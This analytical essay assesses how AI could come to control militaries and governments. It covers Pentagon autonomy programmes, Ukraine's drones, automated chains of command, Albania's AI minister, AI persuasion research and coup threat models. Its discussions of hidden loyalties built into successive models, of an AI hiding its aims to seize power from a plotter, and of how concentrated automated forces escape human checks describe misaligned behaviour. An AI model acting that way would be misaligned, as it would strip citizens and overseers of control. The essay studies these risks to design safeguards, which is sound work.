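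The Pentagon's Replicator programme is the clearest case of several barriers acting together. It started in 2023 with the aim of fielding "multiple thousands" of expendable autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, whereas most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Officials who worked on Replicator blamed purchasing rules and a selection committee drawn from the armed services. Weak manufacturing also limited deliveries.

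The Pentagon has since removed some barriers. Over 18 months, it cleared away obstacles that were not written into law, according to War on the Rocks, a defence publication. But the same article warns that AI will stay confined to a handful of offices unless the Pentagon also builds up its policies, workforce and infrastructure. Removing checks can also limit how much soldiers use AI. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 per cent to the staff of its testing office. That may bring drones to units sooner, but Steckler expects soldiers' trust to determine how widely they use AI, and a captain who doubts a system is unlikely to trust it more if fewer people have tested it.

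Steckler doesn't say how many years any of this will take. His most important finding may be in the last column of the table, where he expects a major war to lower most of the eight barriers, several of them at once. The barriers are therefore far from independent, which matters for his argument that the obstacles to a takeover compound. A major war is also when a state would most want to hand its forces to AI, so it could do so most easily when it most wanted to. He has a good reply, which is that a war might end before the factories, training and doctrine caught up.

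Software spreads more easily than drones because copies don't have to be manufactured. Maven reached tens of thousands of users while Replicator was struggling to deliver its first thousand drones. For some years, then, AI is likely to do much more of the planning than of the fighting, and people will still have to carry out its plans.

### What the Pentagon has asked for and what Congress has done

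The largest sign of faster change is the Pentagon's budget request for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for fiscal year 2027, up from the $225.9 million the group received the year before, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026). The request, about 240 times the previous year's funding, is for research, development and testing. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, called the group a "pathfinder" that tries out systems with companies, and said the military services would run many of the resulting programmes. The budget's drone and counter-drone items total nearly $74 billion, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026).

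The military has also begun to reorganise. In April 2026 General Francis Donovan, who heads US operations in Latin America and the Caribbean, ordered the creation of an autonomous warfare command within his headquarters. U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) lists the new command's tasks as countering drug cartels and other threats and responding to natural disasters. Once fully established, it will use autonomous, semi-autonomous and remotely operated systems. The announcement mentions no change in who may approve an attack.

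Hegseth announced plans for something much bigger at Quantico, Virginia, on 30 September: an Autonomous Warfare Command with a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Most combatant commands direct operations with forces that the Army, Navy and other services supply. This one would also have some control over people, money and purchasing, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*. Hegseth describes its job as spreading autonomous systems "in the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

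The Pentagon hopes to open the Autonomous Warfare Command on 1 October 2027 and needs Congress to agree, but several outlets wrote as if it already existed. Examples include The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) and Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command*. Until the command opens, an interim effort called Project Agincourt will bring soldiers and companies together to adapt equipment quickly. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed a four-star command for robotic warfare in June, before Hegseth took up the idea.

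Most of the money was in doubt by November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) puts $53.6 billion for drones in the part of the budget that depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority of the Senate pass certain spending. Since the full request was $54.6 billion, nearly all of the group's money probably depends on the reconciliation bill. According to Myers's *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (2026), the money to start the new command depends on it too. Republicans would have to pass the bill almost alone, and they lose control of both chambers in January 2027.

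The appropriations committees, which write the annual spending bills, disliked the plan. House appropriators called it "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding to Regular Appropriations*. Senate appropriators released a bill on 16 November that would give the group an additional $3 billion, about an eighteenth of the Pentagon's request but 13 times what the group received the year before. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that progress on drones and other priorities needs steady annual increases and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not achieve it.

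By late November 2026, Congress had approved neither the $54.6 billion nor the four-star command, and even the $3 billion was only a committee's proposal. The government was running on stopgap funding due to expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). If Congress extends that funding for the whole year, which Legal 500 considers a growing risk, the group's budget could stay close to its old level. The defence policy bill that might create the command was also unfinished, and Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it together with the spending bill (Defense Daily, *Kaine*).

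The requests are good evidence of what the Pentagon wants but weaker evidence of what it will have in 2030. The same was true of Replicator's promise of thousands of drones. Funding drones does not by itself change the directive on human judgement, although the Pentagon would have a much stronger reason to rewrite it if it had a million of them.

### Ukraine's drones still have pilots

Ukraine shows how fast a country can adopt drones when it has to. It makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month and uses about 9,000 a day, according to Steckler's Carnegie study. Testing and approving a new unmanned system used to take one to two years and can now take as little as two weeks. Drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in The Korea Times.

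Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting. Every unmanned system there needs at least one pilot, and many need a crew. A new pilot takes about three months to become minimally effective. The fibre-optic cables that protect some drones from jamming also tether them to their pilots. Ukraine is therefore strong evidence that an army can adopt machines quickly, but much weaker evidence that it can do without people.

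Automation of a single step can still reduce the number of people an army needs for each result. The study cites a 2025 CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, getting 100 drones to their targets takes

100 / 0.15 ≈ 667 flights without it, and 100 / 0.75 ≈ 133 flights with it

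so pilots fly a fifth as many missions for the same number of arrivals. Not all of those drones hit anything, because their precision remains low. But the number of people behind each arrival falls by about 80 per cent, even though no drone flies without a pilot. An army could go a long way towards needing few soldiers before it fielded a single weapon that needed none.

### Weapons an AI would not have to seize

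In August 2026 Khursheed and Turner published *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. They argue that militaries are giving AIs capabilities they would otherwise have to seize. Steckler treats their post as a summary of the view he opposes.

The argument is strong because an AI would find it hard to seize a force that people operate. To overthrow a government with Steckler's old company, an AI would have to get into secured hangars and find people willing to fly the helicopters. If the Army instead bought armed drones that launched themselves and put an AI in charge of them, a misaligned AI would already have what it needed. Guards and locked hangars would not stop it, because the Army would have given it access for ordinary military reasons.

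Steckler could accept all of this, since it is the first of his own three routes to power. He disputes how far and how fast the handover will go. His point about narrow AI is important here. A chip that keeps a drone flying towards a truck after the radio link fails has no plans of its own, and it gives nothing to a separate AI that does have plans. Counting drones therefore overstates how much armed forces have handed over. A better count would include only weapons that one AI system could do three things with, without human help:

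- launch them;
- choose their targets;
- refuel, rearm and repair them for the next attack.

Few if any of Ukraine's 9,000 drones a day would pass even the first test. The third test matters because a force that nobody rearms can fight only once. One company told Steckler that the catapults for larger drones in Ukraine break after about twenty launches. Failing the third test makes a takeover harder to sustain, but a drone force would still be dangerous because a single attack could be enough to kill a government's leaders.

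Some of Steckler's evidence supports the other side. In the Carnegie study, he expects autonomy to arrive sooner in large, expensive aircraft, which can carry powerful computers and good sensors. He thinks the computing and sensors for an unmanned fighter such as Anduril's YFQ-44A are probably achievable very soon, and he foresees many cheap drones with operators alongside far fewer large autonomous ones. So the first weapons that need no pilot may be among the most powerful. An AI that controlled 200 such aircraft would have a dangerous share of America's firepower, even though they would be a tiny share of its equipment, but it would still depend on ground crews to load them.

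Khursheed and Turner make the stronger case about where armed forces are heading. The Pentagon's requests, the planned command and Ukraine's factories all suggest a trend towards more capable machines and fewer people for each attack. Steckler is closer to the truth about 2026, when people still launch, aim and reload nearly everything. How long that remains so depends heavily on whether the United States fights a major war. His confidence that the military won't hand over enough control is hard to reconcile with his own finding that such a war would lower most of the barriers to doing so.

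### Fewer people who can refuse

In an October 2026 analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Stefan Torges focuses more on what happens to any military as machines replace its people than on whether an AI wants power. He describes a military as a network in which each level breaks an order into smaller ones. "Take and hold this island" becomes instructions to steer a ship, prepare landing craft and attack particular positions. The commander controls the force because each level obeys the one above. But each level can also refuse in rare cases, so a mistaken or criminal order from the top does not automatically reach everyone below.

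Automation removes this safeguard one level at a time. In the "loyal wingman" designs that the US Air Force is developing, the pilot of a crewed fighter directs a handful of drones, which replace other pilots who could have hesitated. In a further step, a lead drone receives an instruction to suppress the air defences in a sector and divides the work among the rest. The human then moves up a level, where the same thing could in principle happen again.

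The number of people at each level falls quickly toward the top of a chain of command. If each commander in a small force has five direct subordinates, and there are four levels below the person at the top, the force has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 people.

| Levels automated, from the bottom up | People left in the chain |
|---|---|
| None | 781 |
| One | 156 |
| Two | 31 |
| Three | 6 |
| Four | 1 |

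Each step removes about four-fifths of those who remain. Torges's main point is that the danger grows well before the last row. The danger depends on how few people or systems control a decisive share of the force, since compromising six is easier than compromising 781.

Torges names three kinds of actor that could take advantage of this. An outside enemy might gain control of a system near the top. An insider, possibly the legitimate commander, might use the force for a coup. Or the AI systems in the chain might be misaligned or make a catastrophic mistake. His argument therefore connects the dependence claim and the coup claim, which otherwise require quite different actors.

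He assumes that the machines are perfectly loyal. Developers could also build machines that sometimes refuse, but this would not restore the check that human refusal provided if every machine ran the same model. Suppose a leader orders 100 units to fire on a peaceful crowd, and each unit has a 70 per cent chance of obeying. If human commanders decide independently, about 70 units obey, and the chance that 90 or more do is less than one in 500,000. If all the units run one model that makes the same choice everywhere, there is a 70 per cent chance that every unit obeys and a 30 per cent chance that none does.

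On average 70 units obey in both cases, but a leader who needs nearly all of them has almost no chance of getting them with human commanders and a very good chance with the machines. Human commanders don't decide independently, though. They talk to each other, share training and watch what other units do, so a real army lies somewhere between the two cases and seems very unlikely to be as uniform as copies of one program.

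A well-made model would have an advantage over human soldiers because it would not fire out of panic, revenge or fear of its sergeant. At My Lai, 100 copies that reliably refused to shoot civilians would have been far better than the US Army company that massacred them. But the conduct of every copy would depend on the same set of rules and on whoever could change it.

### Torges's three protections

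States have long had nuclear weapons, which give a few people overwhelming force. Torges finds three kinds of protection in nuclear command that might also suit an automated army. The nuclear examples in the table are widely known.

| Protection | What it protects | Nuclear model |
|---|---|---|
| *Integrity of command*: the force acts only on genuine orders | The commander's control, against impostors and altered orders | Coded locks on warheads, and crews who authenticate a launch order |
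| *Containment*: no single person or system can reach too much of the force | The rest of the force, after one part fails | Separate submarines, missile fields and bombers |
| *Soundness of command*: someone checks the orders given at the top | The country, against its own commander's mistakes or crimes | Russia's reported need for codes from two briefcases, and officers' duty to refuse an illegal order |

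Integrity of command is mostly a matter of authentication and secure equipment, and it does nothing about a genuine order to arrest the legislature.

Containment accepts that something will eventually go wrong and limits the damage. Take a force of 1,000 drones under one control system that has a 2 per cent chance of failing badly in a given year. The owners then face a 2 per cent chance of losing all 1,000. If they divide the drones among ten separate systems, each with the same independent 2 per cent chance, the chance that at least one fails rises to

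1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

but each failure affects only 100 drones, and the chance of losing half the force or more falls below one in a million. The owners suffer more small failures in exchange for hardly any risk of a total one. The benefit disappears if all ten systems run the same software and share its faults, and for that reason Torges's version of containment includes avoiding any weakness that the whole force has in common. It also has a military price, because a commander may need all 1,000 drones in one place at short notice.

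Soundness of command is the only one of the three aimed at the person in charge. Torges mentions two forms of it. A force might need more than one party to agree before it acts, or subordinates might refuse orders on narrow grounds such as legality. For orders from the president, American nuclear forces rely mainly on the second form. The president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch. Two officers must act together to launch a missile, but their role is to check that the order is genuine. In 2017 General John Hyten, who then commanded those forces, said publicly that he would tell a president if an order was illegal and look for a lawful alternative. An automated force would have nobody in Hyten's position unless its designers included such a role.

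Commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, which keep the force under their control. They often resist the third protection because it limits their own actions, and Torges points out that they usually have to agree before anyone can introduce it. Hegseth similarly refused to let Anthropic hold a veto.

Commanders have practical reasons, as well as a wish for power, to resist machines that can refuse orders. Suppose a force issues 100,000 orders in a campaign, 10 of them manifestly unlawful, and its machines refuse 90 per cent of the unlawful orders and 1 per cent of the rest. They would stop 9 unlawful orders and about 1,000 legitimate ones, some of which would have protected soldiers under fire. No commander would accept that for long, which favours Torges's narrow criteria. A check could apply only to orders that commit a large part of the force or use it inside the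 country. With 20 such orders a year, the same error rate would produce about one wrongful refusal every five years, which a second official could review.

Such checks are also easier to apply to nuclear command than to an army of drones. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the delay hasn't slowed daily operations, whereas a drone force may fight every day. This is another reason to reserve the check for a few large decisions. Commanders are unlikely to ask for it, so a legislature would probably have to require it. Congress has yet to pass the law that would create the Autonomous Warfare Command, and it could include the requirement there.

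## Political authority

Whoever commanded an automated army might occupy a capital in a morning, but they would still need ministries, courts and banks to accept their orders. In March 1920 rebel troops took Berlin without a fight and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, as chancellor. He gave up four days later, after senior civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank refused to pay out money on his signature, and a general strike shut down the city.

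An AI that directed a government would need the same six things as one that directed a campaign, though they take different forms. Suppose it had to get a hospital built:

| Condition | What it means for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Information | Patient numbers, the state of the budget, the builders' bids and past work |
| Judgement | Choosing the best bid, and deciding whether schools need the money more |
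| Accepted authority | A law that makes the AI's choice binding, or an official who signs whatever it recommends |
| Channels | The procurement website, the official gazette, the payment system |
| Compliant offices | Officials who draw up the contract, a treasury that pays, courts that enforce it |
| Continued operation | Servers, maintenance and a legal basis that survive a change of government |

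Authority matters even more in political operations than in military ones. A drone with a valid key takes off even if its orders are unlawful, but no builder will start work on a contract that the treasury won't pay and the courts won't enforce.

Software with no legal authority can still direct an office if officials let its outputs take effect. In the late 2010s Australia's welfare agency used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to find overpaid benefits. The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI, spreading a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, and honestly claimed benefits while out of work for the other half, appeared to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, so the agency demanded money back. It sent such demands to hundreds of thousands of people before the government conceded in court in 2019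 that a debt calculated this way had no proper legal basis.

An AI could gain political power by holding office, advising officeholders, becoming indispensable to the state, or serving people who seize power.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania has come closest to giving an AI public office. On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI avatar, as minister of state for artificial intelligence. The European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025) describes Diella's portfolio as overseeing public procurement. The state's information agency had built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, originally to help citizens use the government's website. Rama promised that the power to award tenders would move "step-by-step" from the ministries to the AI, but Firstpost noted that the government had not disclosed how much human oversight the AI would have.

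Rama told the New York Times that Diella is useful in "a country of cousins" because software has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) repeats his remarks.

Diella's legal position was much more modest. The president's decrees of September 2025 made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister". Two weeks after the announcement, Kayser-Bril pointed out in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that Diella was not really part of the government. Thirty-nine opposition deputies asked the Constitutional Court to strike the provisions down anyway, and the court refused on 8 October 2026.

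The court rejected the request mainly on procedural grounds. It held that the decrees addressed one person, the prime minister, and laid down no general rules, so it could not review them in this type of case. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the judges also described Diella as a platform for processing tender data, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. They added that no technology can create, extend, transfer or replace the powers that the constitution and the law give to officials, and that officials must be able to suspend such a system if someone might have tampered with its data. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges dissented and would have annulled the provisions.

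On this reasoning Diella could not legally award a single contract. It is less clear who would answer for a bad recommendation, and an observer quoted by the Lowy Institute joked that politicians could "blame the bot". The decrees make Rama responsible for the project, but Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, found a year after the launch that the government had named nobody as legally responsible for Diella. Rama can therefore answer to parliament for the project as a whole, but a builder who loses a tender still doesn't know whose decision to appeal against.

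Diella had no staff or budget by September 2026, and Pérez described its role in tenders as still in development. In a video reported in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, the avatar presented a new model of centralised procurement. It claimed to have had more than 3 million interactions with the public and helped with over 160,000 official documents since January 2025, but neither figure concerns the awarding of tenders. In November 2026 Rama was still aiming for procurement run entirely by AI, according to 24 Orë's *IA do të jetë ndryshim loje”, Rama nga Parisi*.

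The actress Anila Bisha, who had agreed to lend her face and voice to the website's assistant, is suing the government for a million euros because she never agreed to play a minister. A Tirana court refused to suspend Diella while the case continues. Separately, prosecutors suspect the leaders of the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, a summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, also reports that no court has convicted anyone and that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders.

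One detail of that investigation tests Rama's argument better than anything Diella has done. Prosecutors suspect the same group of having a businessman kidnapped in August 2025. His kidnappers threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's complaints about more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. An AI that scored every bid perfectly would have had a record of the withdrawn complaints but not of the threat.

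Albania's parliament could give an AI real powers by law, though the court's reasoning suggests that it might have to amend the constitution first. It would be easier to get around the ruling by having an official who doesn't read the bids sign every award that Diella recommends. Diella would then be directing procurement, although the awards would legally be the official's.

### Leaders who take an AI's advice

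An adviser doesn't need to hold public office, because the leader who signs the orders has the authority. Leaders have already started to consult chatbots. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked them for a second opinion. If an AI could reliably persuade leaders to do what it advised, it might direct a government through them.

The best evidence on how well AI persuades people comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which first appeared in June. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

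| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion (points, compared with the control group) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. After about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, 43 of them returned and moved opinion by 9.7 points, about 4 points less than the AI did.

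In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

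When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, and neither was the effect of the AI or the human persuaders on donations.

These results would alarm anyone running an election campaign, but they do not show that an AI could steer a government. The participants talked to a stranger about policies they had no power over. A finance minister is advised by a department that knows the subject, answers to a party that may remove her, and hears from opposing lobbyists who can use an equally persuasive AI. She can also insist on a one-page memo, which would remove much of the advantage the AI gets from producing more text.

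Most important decisions also need more than one person's consent. Suppose a new tax needs five people to agree, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of doing so. Now let an AI raise each chance by 13 points, which treats a shift in opinion, very generously, as an equal shift in the chance of a yes. The probability that all five agree goes from

0.30⁵ ≈ 0.2 per cent to 0.43⁵ ≈ 1.5 per cent

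so the tax still almost certainly fails. In a dictatorship where one person decides, the same AI would raise the chance from 30 to 43 per cent. Persuasion is worth more to an AI where power is already concentrated.

The experiments may also understate an adviser's influence. A leader might talk to an AI adviser every day for years, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or add to the effect. An adviser can also shape a decision without changing anyone's mind. If a bank fails and there are twenty reasonable responses, an AI might list only three, and the leader would choose freely among them without learning about the others. This kind of influence requires no skill in argument, and the study didn't test it. A list prepared by civil servants who hadn't consulted the same model would be a good check on it.

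### One company's AI as the only defence

Ajeya Cotra's dependence claim does not require an AI to persuade anyone. Her argument, published on the blog Planned Obsolescence, starts from crime and defence, and runs roughly like this:

1. AI lets attackers find software flaws, commit fraud, spread propaganda and hunt people with drones faster than unaided people can respond.
2. Police, auditors and armies therefore need AI to defend against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars.
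3. Once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company that leads by a few months pulls far ahead of its rivals.
4. Nothing except that company's AI can then defend the state against that company's AI.
5. The state has to rely on the company, and on whoever decides what its AI obeys.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Suppose an AI's capability doubles every 16 weeks and one company leads by 16 weeks, so its system is twice as capable as its nearest rival's. If automated research shortens the doubling time to two weeks and the company is still 16 weeks ahead, the gap grows to eight doublings, which makes its system 256 times as capable. The numbers are invented, and no single number really measures capability, but the example shows why Cotra worries about a lead that seems harmless today.

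Her opponents have to argue that progress will speed up only a little or that rivals will be able to copy the leader's methods quickly. In either case, a government that distrusts one supplier can turn to another. The Pentagon did this in 2026, when it ordered its forces off Claude and allowed up to six months for the change. It could allow that long because other companies' models were nearly as good, but in the fast case above, six months would be 13 doublings.

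Governments could try to keep several companies level with one another, but Cotra doubts that anyone could arrange this precisely. Companies in a close race also have less time to make their systems safe. Having rival suppliers protects better against an ambitious owner than against a flaw that the suppliers' systems share. Cotra expects developers to train their systems in broadly similar ways, so the AIs that run two hostile armies might both be misaligned and might cooperate against both governments.

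Her own proposals would require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls so that no chief executive could secretly change this. A third party would have to verify both. The first requirement would stop a company from keeping its best system to itself, though it would also put dangerous capabilities on the market sooner. The second doesn't settle what a model should do in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court disagree about what the law requires.

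A simpler reply to Cotra is that governments, unlike companies, have police, courts and control of the electricity supply. A state can arrest executives or take over a data centre. This reply is strong as long as the police can operate without the company's AI, so a government that means to rely on these powers would have to use them before its police depend on the AI.

### Could a government go back?

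A state that regretted its dependence might return to the old way of working, if enough people still knew how. Imagine a tax office that used to employ 10,000 caseworkers and now uses AI. Each experienced caseworker can train two new ones a year, so the staff triples annually. The time it takes to get back to 10,000 depends on how many the office kept:

| Caseworkers kept | Years to return to 10,000 |
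|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 2 |
| 100 | about 4 |
| 10 | about 6 |

Keeping 1,000 people whom the office doesn't need from day to day is expensive, and a finance ministry will be tempted to cut them. But even with the largest reserve in the table, rebuilding the office takes two years, which is too slow to help if an AI could stop collecting taxes tomorrow. A reserve protects a government best if it is large enough to run the most important services immediately, at a lower standard.

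*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their societies without a dominant company, a coup or an AI that seeks power. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute in most of these roles, competition will push firms and governments to use it. Institutions would then have less reason to look after people, even if everyone kept the vote.

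Losses in one area would also make losses in others more likely. Companies that earned most of their money from AI could spend some of it lobbying for laws that favoured AI. Those laws would weaken people's position further, and a culture increasingly produced by machines might make the change seem normal.

Taxation is a simple example of how citizens could lose bargaining power. If a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages, a strike by half the workforce costs it 40 per cent of its revenue, so it has to negotiate. If AI companies come to pay most of the taxes and wages bring in only 10 per cent, the same strike costs it 5 per cent. Governments that live on oil are a partial precedent, since many of them have listened to their citizens less than governments that depend on ordinary taxpayers. Norway, the usual counterexample, was a well-established democracy before it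 found oil, which suggests that institutions set up early can survive the loss of this bargaining power.

Another objection is that machines took over most farm work in rich countries without making people there powerless, because factories and offices needed them. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that AI differs from a tractor if it can also do the new jobs. Their argument therefore depends heavily on how completely AI replaces workers. People would keep a good deal of bargaining power if the economy still needed a third of its workers for important work.

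Voters could also choose to reverse the process, and any single step would be easy enough to undo. A country could, for example, bring back human judges or tax inspectors. But a country that did so alone would pay more than its rivals for the same services, and the longer it waited, the more steps it would have to reverse together.

Even if Kulveit and colleagues are entirely right, it would not follow that an AI directed the state. Thousands of systems, each doing what its owner asked, might push a country in a direction that nobody chose and no system planned. The bold claims about AI and government require one system, or several acting together, to meet all six conditions, while gradual disempowerment requires only that people meet fewer and fewer of them.

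### Coups without supporters

Davidson and colleagues begin their April 2025 report by observing that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to run the offices and workers to produce goods, so no one person ever holds all the power. Kapp's 1920 coup in Germany had soldiers behind it but failed because officials and workers did not cooperate. In mature democracies, soldiers rarely join coups, partly because each expects the others to stay loyal to the constitution.

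AI that could do all these jobs would remove the need to win anyone over. Davidson and colleagues have in mind systems far beyond those of 2025, better than top human experts at such things as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and able to control robots that replace soldiers. They identify three risk factors:

- *Loyalty to one leader.* A head of state who is also commander-in-chief can demand, with some justification, that military AI obey his orders. If its developers train it to follow both the law and the president, and never settle which comes first, it may help him when he breaks the law.
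- *Hidden loyalty.* A company's chief executive could have AI systems build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Each generation could pass it on to the next, until an army bought a version that had passed every test.
- *Exclusive access.* A few executives or officials might have the strongest AI to themselves, because it was too dangerous to release or because AI had replaced the researchers who used to work with it.

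Each factor makes the others worse. A president with sole access to the best AI could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, and an executive whose AI was much better than the auditors' could give a model a loyalty they couldn't find. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. Researchers could already train models to deceive their users, but the deception was crude and took a lot of technical work.

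An elected leader could stage such a coup without robots by using AI to find gaps in the constitution, watch opponents and replace officials who objected. He would already hold a lawful office, so he wouldn't have Kapp's problem of officials refusing to accept his signature.

Davidson and colleagues propose remedies for both developers and governments. The table sorts the main ones by the risk they mostly address.

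| Risk | Developers should | Governments should |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to one leader | Train models to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and have several outside groups test this | Ban partisan use of government AI, and let nobody direct enough military AI to stage a coup |
| Hidden loyalty | Audit models, training data and code, with security that also binds senior executives | Buy military AI from several suppliers |
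| Exclusive access | Share strong capabilities with several independent groups, and disclose what their models can do | Avoid a single national AI project where possible, and give the legislature its own technical experts |

They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. They answer that he could not remove all of them alone, and that many leaders would never consider a coup unless they saw a clear opportunity. This seems right, but it is a stronger argument for protections that are already working before a crisis.

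Buying from several suppliers divides an automated army much as Torges recommends. This makes a total failure far less likely but a partial failure more likely, and a partial failure may be enough for a coup. Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. If three suppliers each equipped a third of an army, one supplier's third might also be enough. Having several suppliers therefore helps only if somebody can quickly order the other two-thirds to intervene.

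A common objection is that anyone who uses AI to take power has to trust it. A plotter cannot rehearse a coup with the real army, and he may not be able to tell whether the AI is loyal to him, to the company that built it or to nobody. Davidson and colleagues partly agree, since they think people are unlikely to use an obviously misaligned AI. But an AI that hid its aims might help a plotter succeed and then seize power from him.

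The objection would reassure us more if human accomplices were reliable. Suppose a plotter needs 20 people, and each has a 5 per cent chance of giving him away. The chance that none of them does is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 per cent

The plotter would see an AI that he thought had a 30 per cent chance of betraying him as the better choice. The AI still needs engineers to keep it running, as Gunitsky mentions, but a dictator can watch a few dozen engineers more closely than an army. When a human accomplice talks to the police, the coup usually fails and the constitution survives, but if an AI turns on the plotter after the coup has succeeded, the country has already lost its government. Distrust of AI may deter cautious plotters, but it does little to protect everyone else from a reckless one.

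A plotter with a perfectly loyal robot army could still fail as Kapp did if people ran the central bank, the tax office and the ministries. He could threaten them, but it is hard to run a country by threatening every official who knows how a payment system works. If AI already ran those offices and obeyed whoever headed the government, no officials would be left to refuse his orders. A legislature worried about coups would therefore have to consider AI in civil offices as well as in drones. It could, for example, require people who answer to different institutions to approve the largest payments, and require offices to keep enough staff who know how to stop a payment.
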